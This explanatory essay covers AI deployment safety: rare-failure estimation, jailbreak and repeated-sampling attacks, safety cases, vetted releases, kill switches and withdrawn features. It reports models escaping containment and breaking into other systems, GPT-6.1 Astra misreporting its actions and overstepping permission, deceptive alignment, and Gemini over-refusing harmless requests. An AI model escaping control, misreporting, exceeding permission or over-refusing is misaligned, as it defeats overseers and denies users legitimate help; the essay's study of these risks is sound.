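A language model is easier to test in bulk than a flight computer, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But air currents aren't chosen to crash an aeroplane, whereas some people deliberately look for inputs that will make a model misbehave. When one of them posts a jailbreak online, a failure that random users would meet once in ten billion conversations may happen a thousand times in an evening. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also notes that jailbreaks can make supposedly rare failures much more common.

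Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender 5 times in a trillion. For one rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 times in a thousand, about 300 million times higher. Only the higher rate could be checked by direct sampling.

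An attacker can also repeat a request many times. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 313 dangerous requests. When they took only its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Frontier models have additional safeguards, but a developer that tests each request once may still miss many failures.

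Ordinary use changes too. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, third-party tools and the time of year among the reasons past conversations may not predict future ones well. For example, if a model has just gained access to people's email, ten million earlier chats without a failure are weak evidence about how it will behave with that access.

Meanwhile, the model keeps changing. Williams and colleagues studied four GPT-5 models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026, so each had roughly two months before the next arrived. Even two months at full traffic without a failure would still be compatible with three failures in the following two months, or 18 a year, and by then most users would have a different model. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, and that engineers must run the changed program for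 a long time before they can be confident in the fix. They had no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so they couldn't calculate how much of the old evidence still applied. AI developers have the same problem when comparing two sets of weights.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Because a developer can't wait for enough traffic, researchers have tried to get more information from each test. A simple count treats every refusal of a dangerous request as the same success, whether the model had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference in probability to forecast failures before any occur.

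The researchers first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that these scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the scores and extend it to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

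Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. Making the group ten times rarer reduces the size of the exponent from 9 to 6, or by a third. If this pattern continues, each further factor of ten reduces it by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 500. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore give warning of a serious problem even if the model refused every time.

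Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the queries. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they may persuade a developer to release a dangerous model.

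Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way to give the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often unusual system prompts would lead Claude to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst prompt.

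The largest deployment they simulated was about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked its forecasts at that scale. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts. The forecasts therefore account for more traffic, but not for a change in what people ask.

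### Making the failure common

This method needs a lot of compute to measure small elicitation probabilities, though several groups reduced the amount in 2026. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which engineers alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the altered copy gives a harmful answer in 200 of 1,000 attempts, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the original model. The estimate for the original is 200/1,000 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would find one such answer in 10,000 attempts on average. Angell and colleagues matched the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

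Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model from before safety training with one from after it to calculate how the training changed the probability of each word fragment. They then push the probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure is common enough to count. From those failures, they estimate how quickly the rate falls as they undo the push. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

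Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining the weights of a copy of the model to make the event likely. For the rarest events on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. They used small models and artificial events because they needed to know the true probability by other means. If the altered copy keeps failing in the same way, the estimate will miss other ways the original might fail.

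These three methods estimate the risk for prompts that somebody has already chosen. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the inputs that cause failures. Directly measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% would take about ten million runs. But failures cluster. On one type of maths problem, 82% of the errors by a small OpenAI model involved the fraction 2/7. The search learns which inputs cause errors and tests them more often, so it needed up to 156 times fewer runs. Kim and colleagues had to leave out problems on which a model almost never failed, because the search needs some failures to learn from. It would probably have the same difficulty with catastrophic failures.

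Outsiders can't alter a company's private weights, so Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work from prompts and answers alone. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, create variations of them and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, five rounds reach events with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. They applied this to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they measured excessively long answers, and their prompts were strings of tokens that few people would type. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

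A developer could repeat most of these tests for every new model, since they take thousands of runs instead of years of traffic, and that would help when updates are frequent. But the developer still wouldn't know which prompts an attacker will invent next month, and one clever prompt can matter more than the average result over a billion ordinary ones.

### What a safety case adds

When no amount of live use would be enough, a developer needs other kinds of evidence and a way to combine them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly requires its software contractors to justify the particular system they deliver, not just show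 that they followed an approved process.

Suppose a developer claims that public access to a model won't give anyone substantial help with a biological weapon. The best argument would be that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If experts can't get useful help even from a copy with its safeguards removed, a jailbreak won't get it either, and the amount of live traffic hardly matters. This argument also covers attackers who would not have appeared in any canary release.

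Once a model has enough knowledge to help cause a catastrophe, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold. Much of the evidence will again be counts of failed attacks, and the rule of three limits how low a failure rate those counts can establish, so the argument is weakest for the most dangerous models.

A developer can sometimes avoid relying on the model's behaviour. An agent without the password to a database can't delete it, however badly it behaves. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British guideline for nuclear plants that took this approach. Engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add a separate safety mechanism if a plant needed better protection.

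A safety case also makes it easier to see which evidence an update has invalidated. For example, new weights would require new tests of the model's knowledge and of the classifier that guards it, but evidence that the agent has no database password would remain valid. Without a written argument, staff might repeat every test or assume that the old results still apply.

But people still have to judge whether the argument is complete and whether its assumptions are true. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* includes a case study on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and tests while pursuing different goals. A deceptive model and a safe one could both pass every test, so reviewers would have to decide how far to trust other evidence.

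Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to include such doubts, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption is false:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the assumption is true) + P(the assumption is false)

Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is one in a million, provided its testers are as skilled as real attackers. If it is 99% sure that they are, it can only claim that the chance is no higher than about 1%, which is 10,000 times the original figure. The 99% is itself a judgement, and another ten million clean conversations would do little to improve it, though hiring better testers might help.

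## Is it safer to release by trust than by random sample?

Testers can imitate attackers, but real attackers can try to misuse the model as soon as they have access to it. A staged rollout usually starts with randomly chosen users. That works for ordinary bugs, because any large group will run into much the same ones, but it does little to keep the model away from the few people who would use it to cause serious harm.

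### One attacker in the sample

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users intend serious harm, and the developer gives a new model to a random 1% of users. Each of the 100 has a 99% chance of missing out, so the chance that at least one gets the model is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Google's rule of thumb is to release a new version to 0.1% of users on the first day, 1% on the second and 10% on the third. The chance would then be about 10% on the first day, 63% on the second and nearly 100% on the third. An attacker can also raise their own chance of getting into a 1% sample from 1% to 63% by opening 100 accounts.

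The canary still reduces the risk if most attackers would fail. If each attacker with access has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 63% after a full release, but about 1% during the canary. But the full release follows unless engineers learn something that makes them stop. On a service with 100 million users, they would have to find about one attacker among a million people. Someone who found a good jailbreak during the canary could also keep it secret until the rollout was complete.

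A much smaller random sample would be safer, because 10,000 of those 100 million users would include an attacker only about 1% of the time. But most of the 10,000 would use the model for homework and email, so the developer would learn little about its most dangerous abilities. Vetting lets the developer give those 10,000 places to people with confirmed identities who need such abilities for legitimate work.

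A random sample is still better for finding faults in everyday behaviour, because vetted users are unlike most users. Security engineers would probably have told OpenAI little about how GPT-4o's flattery affected lonely people.

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI tried a different kind of staged release in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth that size because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, it shared unreleased versions with a few research groups.

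OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, mainly by model size, so the public got a weak version first and a stronger one later. Anyone could download the weights, so OpenAI couldn't reverse any stage. It also didn't fully control the schedule, since two computer science graduates published their own replica of the full model in August.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic didn't plan to make the model generally available. It kept the weights on servers it could control and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

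The early users of a canary help the developer find faults in the new version, whereas Glasswing's partners were supposed to use Mythos Preview to find faults in other software before attackers had a similar model. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

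By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

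The partners' advantage is temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same case for giving defenders early access, describing a brief "defender's window". The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time, because attackers with the next model can still exploit flaws that partners have found but nobody has patched. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them.

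### One model in two versions

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Anthropic had to suspend both models within days. The arrangement resembles a feature flag, since everyone uses the same model but only chosen users get its full cyber abilities.

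Safety classifiers provide much of the protection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. For Fable 5, it made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. When a request is blocked, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Some programmers and security staff therefore lose Fable 5's help with legitimate work, but Anthropic can offer everyone the model's other abilities.

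A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough to offer Mythos-level cyber abilities to the public. Fable 5 doesn't really contradict this, because Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and with Fable 5 it gave up some precision and blocked many defenders along with the attackers.

The company had also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. This staging is sensible because the company can learn how a classifier fails while a failure would do limited damage.

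Vetting the users of Mythos 5 protects the public only as well as the classifiers on Fable 5 do, because an attacker who can get past them doesn't need to join Glasswing. Many jailbreaks get past the classifiers only within the safety margin, where the requests are unlikely to be harmful. But a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would give its users much of what Anthropic had reserved for its partners. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June, but it thinks complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

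Trusted users need some supervision too. According to *Project Glasswing*, an online digest of the Mythos Preview system card, classifiers monitored the partners for misuse but didn't block their requests. This avoids interrupting legitimate security work, but Anthropic may discover misuse only after the model has answered.

In October Anthropic replaced this division between partners and everyone else with three tiers of access for security professionals. Applicants choose the tier that suits their work, and Glasswing's members move to one called Specialized Access. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has similar vetted programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences.

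### Thirty days for the government

The US government can now be one of a model's first outside users. Before launching Glasswing, Anthropic briefed senior officials on what Mythos Preview could do, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials can also help choose those partners.

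The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities.

Government experts attacking a model for a month should reveal more about deliberate misuse than a month of random traffic would, because they know what real attackers do and can concentrate on it. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with help from its engineers. As with other safety tests, the results would apply only to the versions the officials tested.

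The order gives the government no power to stop a release. It expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, and it doesn't describe a test result that should delay a launch. A model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons wouldn't qualify, since the tests cover cyber abilities.

The length of the government's stage was also a compromise. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

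### Staff as the first users

A developer's own employees normally use a model before any outside partner does. They are easy to vet, but vetting them doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore treats staff use as a separate stage between research and public release, with a safety review before staff use and another before public release.

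When staff use the model, it can reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before allowing staff use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. It also replays past Codex sessions with the new model. The model gets the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. During staff use, monitors check everything the model does, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

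OpenAI gives several reasons for controlling models even more tightly during research. The models haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody reads one by one. Researchers may also run them on a larger scale than customers normally would. In one case, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow.

In 2026 OpenAI's models repeatedly escaped their training or testing environments, and some broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused part of its work twice.

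OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with attacks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that OpenAI's next major model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold.

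OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as it took to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. If staff couldn't clear the alert in that time, the run was supposed to stop.

An OpenAI training job reached the internet on September 20 and ran for hours after the alert because the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. Someone had to stop it by hand. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in a report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The safety case also relied on monitoring to detect any escape, and the monitoring did detect this one.

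From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.

OpenAI now has a system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. An engineer can stop a job even if the researcher didn't write a stop function into the program, because Control Room cuts off the model's output from the software that runs it. This takes up to 35 seconds from the order because servers store each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room itself fails, frontier models' output stops too. That is the right default for a kill switch, though a fault in Control Room could interrupt a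 lot of harmless research.

A faster switch helps only if something triggers it. In September, most of the delay seems to have come before anyone intervened, so cutting the final step to 35 seconds would have saved little time. OpenAI's newer rule stops a job automatically when monitors detect a connection to the internet. That would have saved much more, provided the automatic stop worked this time.

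### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September because, in its words, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) takes these details from a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had also improved by becoming less lazy. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it becomes difficult.

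An A/B test might well have favoured this model. Many users like an assistant that finishes a job without interrupting them, and one that falsely reports an action as done will look successful until somebody checks. In April 2025 OpenAI let good test results outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. This time it didn't accept worse behaviour in some areas in return for an improvement in another, so it seems to have kept its promise to block launches over behaviour.

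This is still only one case, and OpenAI seems to have relied more on judgement than on a fixed limit. The delay was also fairly short, since by mid-November OpenAI had assigned safety ratings to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). We don't know whether OpenAI would have held back the model if a fix had looked a year away, or if a rival had just taken many of its customers.

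### What restricted access costs

Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had room for about 200 after its June expansion. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology company that blogs about AI, pointed out that an organisation outside the project couldn't use Mythos Preview whatever its need, budget or security. A small hospital benefits indirectly if a Glasswing partner fixes software the hospital buys, but nobody will scan a program that the hospital's own staff wrote. The executive order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This should help, but they may lack the staff to act on a list of a thousand flaws.

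With restricted access, fewer people can look for faults in the model or check the developer's claims about it. Users found GPT-4o's flattery in a weekend because there were hundreds of millions of them. The twin release partly solves this, since anyone can probe Fable 5, and Anthropic uses a jailbreak reporting programme to keep track of what they find. But the version with fewer safeguards still gets little outside scrutiny.

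Developers can invite independent researchers to assess their models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce do this from a secure environment on the company's premises. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor who can examine only what the company chooses may miss the same faults the company missed.

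Every added partner also makes a leak of access more likely. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider use its account, through a dishonest employee or a stolen password. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. With hundreds of thousands of users, leaks would be routine. Anthropic's partners use its models through its own service or a cloud provider's, so Anthropic can cancel a stolen account, which it couldn't do with stolen weights. But it has to notice the theft first, and a thief may find a useful flaw in an afternoon.

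Competition may be the hardest problem, because it can push developers to shorten every stage. While a developer spends a month on government tests and another two with selected partners, a rival may release a similar model. In August Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, and OpenAI announced its pause a few days later. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

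OpenAI has called for common standards on when development should slow or stop. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If every company had to do this, the careful ones would lose less by waiting. But competitors who agree to slow down take a legal risk. TechSpot reports that calls for slower development by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A minimum period set by law would avoid that problem, but the June executive order sets only a maximum, and only for the government's own tests.

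## When do companies switch off a deployed AI feature, and how?

Even a company that releases a feature slowly, in stages, will sometimes have to withdraw it after it has reached millions of people. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026). AI companies have more often switched features off by hand, after the public found the fault.

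### From one user to the whole model

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment corrections" for the ways a developer can restrict a model already in use. The developer can block abusive users or everyone who is not on an approved list, and can limit how many prompts people send or how many applications run on the model. It can make the model less capable for everyone by shortening its context window, filtering its outputs or preventing it from setting its own subgoals. It can also forbid high-stakes uses such as driving a car, or cut the model off from the web and other tools.

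The last resort is a shutdown, which can mean withdrawing the model from the market, cutting the power to its machines or destroying it. Cutting grid power may not stop the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A developer that still controls its own software can normally stop the model faster through that software.

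O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four phases. In the preparation phase, the developer lists the disasters it considers plausible, decides what evidence would trigger a response to each, and writes down who may act. For example, if someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, staff might call an emergency meeting and move all customers except safety-critical ones to the previous generation of the model.

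Monitoring includes repeated tests of the deployed model, automated checks on its inputs and outputs, and reports from users and outside researchers. Someone also has to separate real incidents from false alarms.

During execution, the developer first contains the incident and then fixes its cause. If a user is designing a pathogen with the model's help, suspending their account may contain the incident. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but the developer still has to stop the model from helping anyone else.

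In the recovery phase, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring it. The developer also works out why its earlier checks missed the problem and tells other developers what it has learned.

Companies now use many of these measures. Before the framework was published, OpenAI had blocked users in Italy and withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have limited their strongest cyber abilities to approved users. Anthropic has an older model answer when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, and OpenAI has published an incident response plan. Companies have disclosed much less about what triggers these measures and who can order them. OpenAI's account of its release process gives no result that would halt a rollout, and Carlucci and colleagues found no public mention of a role with the authority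 to shrink a deployment.

### Four features withdrawn

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people, three weeks after launching the feature, but left the rest of Gemini on. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which suits a request for a picture of football players, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as some historical scenes (Raghavan, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, 2024). The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports that Google announced the pause a day after admitting that Gemini was "missing the mark".

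In December 2024, an iPhone feature that used AI to condense groups of notifications into one sentence gave some BBC readers the false news that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained that month. Apple replied in January with a plan to label the summaries more clearly, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. After more criticism, it disabled summaries for news and entertainment apps, about a month after the BBC's complaint. Other apps kept theirs, now in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

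Apple made the change through a software update. Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone. If so, Apple couldn't have stopped them by turning off a server. It would have needed a setting that each phone checked regularly. Without one, a phone would presumably have kept summarising the news until its owner installed the update.

OpenAI acted about a day after Fast Company reported that thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google's search results. CPO Magazine dates the report to July 30, 2025. Users who shared a conversation by link could also choose to let search engines find it. Some of the conversations contained details that could help identify the user, and Fast Company suggested that people might have meant only to send a link to a friend.

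*OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI at first defended the option's label as "sufficiently clear". On July 31, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option (The Washington Times, 2025). The rest of ChatGPT stayed on. Removing the option didn't take existing pages out of search engines' indexes, so OpenAI also had to get those pages removed.

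xAI moved much more slowly. Cases of people using Grok to put women in bikinis or underwear in photos, without their consent, began to surface in May 2025, and by late December this had become a trend on X. On January 9, 2026, xAI stopped the Grok account on X from making images for anyone except paying subscribers. Everyone else could still edit photos with a separate button on X or in the Grok app.

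On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked people from generating such images through Grok on X in places where they are illegal. By then, an analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images had found that over half showed people in minimal clothing, about 2% of whom appeared to be minors (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California were investigating. TechSpot (2026) relayed reports that the new restriction was easy to get around.

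xAI said it limited the image function to subscribers to prevent anonymous abuse. Identifying users may have deterred some of them, but the restriction left the harmful function available to anyone willing to pay. A lack of technical means doesn't explain the delay, since xAI had disabled Grok's replies within a day when Grok posted antisemitic content in July 2025.

All four companies acted after public criticism. In these cases, internal monitoring either missed the problem or didn't lead to action in time. It may still work in other cases, because a company that finds a fault early can switch the feature off without the public hearing about it. The public statements also don't make clear who made each decision. Stuckey spoke for OpenAI, Raghavan for Google, an unnamed spokesperson for Apple and a safety team for X.

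### The same mistake at other companies

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to share what they learn from incidents so that others don't repeat them. OpenAI's problem with shared chats was in the news, so its rivals could learn about it without a private channel. But three weeks after OpenAI removed its option, Fortune (2025) found Grok conversations in Google's results, including one with instructions for making an illegal drug.

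In July 2026, Reddit users discovered that a particular Google search brought up a long list of shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude, some reportedly containing names, addresses or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). Claude reportedly had the same problem the year before.

People discovered the exposed links over a weekend, and by Monday the search that revealed them no longer worked. Anthropic kept its useful sharing feature available, but many of the exposed links still opened, so people who had saved them could still read the conversations. The company argued that nobody could guess the links and that anyone who shares a conversation makes it public. Disabling the exposed links and letting their owners turn them back on would have been more cautious.

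### The parts of a working switch

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), a legal commentary, criticizes lawmakers for wanting kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A company can settle these questions for its own features before launch.

A switch should turn off as little as possible, because people will hesitate to use one that takes down the whole product. Google could keep Gemini running because it could separately stop it from generating images of people. But the switch also has to cover every way of reaching the harmful function. xAI's first restriction covered one account and left other routes open, so people could still misuse the tool through them.

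The company also needs a replacement for the feature. This is easy for a news summary, because the phone can show the original notifications. For a model that other businesses depend on, O'Brien and colleagues suggest an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The company has to test the fallback for the fault that caused the shutdown. In one of their hypothetical incidents, a model hacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same.

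In that hypothetical, the problem begins at 1 a.m., and the security team understands it by 5 a.m., while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. A real company needs a named person with this authority on call at every hour, and a deputy in case that person doesn't answer. Google tells teams to document manual procedures before launch so that any team member can perform them in an emergency.

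Some companies give this authority to many more people. On Toyota's production lines, any worker could pull a cord to stop production, and Amazon has let customer support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. This makes sense when a mistaken stop does little harm. Restarting should require more people than stopping, because a hasty restart can expose everyone to the fault again.

The trigger needs as much care as the switch. In the same hypothetical incident, an automatic limit cuts off most customers once 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. The faulty model gives unrelated answers to about 15% of requests in the first hour and 30% by the end of the second. But people see only a tenth of these answers and can complain about them, because software uses the rest. If the limit applies to the share of all responses that people mark as unsatisfactory, that share can't exceed 1.5%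 in the first hour:

0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015

The complaint rate reaches 3% only when the fault has spread to 30% of requests and every person who sees a bad answer complains. If the limit instead applies to answers that people have rated, a few minutes of complaints could be enough to reach it.

Automatic triggers matter most when harm builds up quickly and leaves little time to discuss a response. In 2012, a fault in trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. But an automatic trigger could also shut down a working service because of a false alarm, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a full shutdown.

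Regular drills show whether the switch still works. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a software change breaks it without anyone noticing. After a year without a drill, the chance that it is broken is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A monthly drill keeps that chance to about 5%, provided engineers repair whatever they find. In September 2026, OpenAI learned during a real escape, rather than in a drill, that its automatic shutdown for training jobs didn't work. Drills should include the fallback and a phone call to the person in charge, since either can fail even when the switch works.

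### Turning the feature back on

The developer should also decide beforehand what would justify turning a feature back on, because there will be pressure to restore it once it is off. When Google paused Gemini's images of people, Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before they returned. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff to expect better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming.

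Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people about six months later, with a new model. It narrowed the feature, refusing to make photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors, and staged the rollout, starting with paying users and in English (Google, in *New in Gemini*). Some free users got access months later (Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*).

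Apple's news summaries also returned after about six months, in a July 2025 test version of iOS 26. Apple said it had improved them, and users could now turn them on or off for each category of app. The summaries appeared in italics, labeled as AI-generated, and users could report errors directly, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). People who turned on news summaries saw a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information" (9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*).

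Labels and warnings make errors less misleading but don't make them less frequent. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had demanded that Apple keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, which no test can establish. Apple could instead have required 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 1,000 was false. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 representative summaries without an error. Journalists could then have argued about whether that rate was good enough, which would have been more useful than arguing about zero. Neither Apple nor Google gave an error rate when announcing its feature's return.

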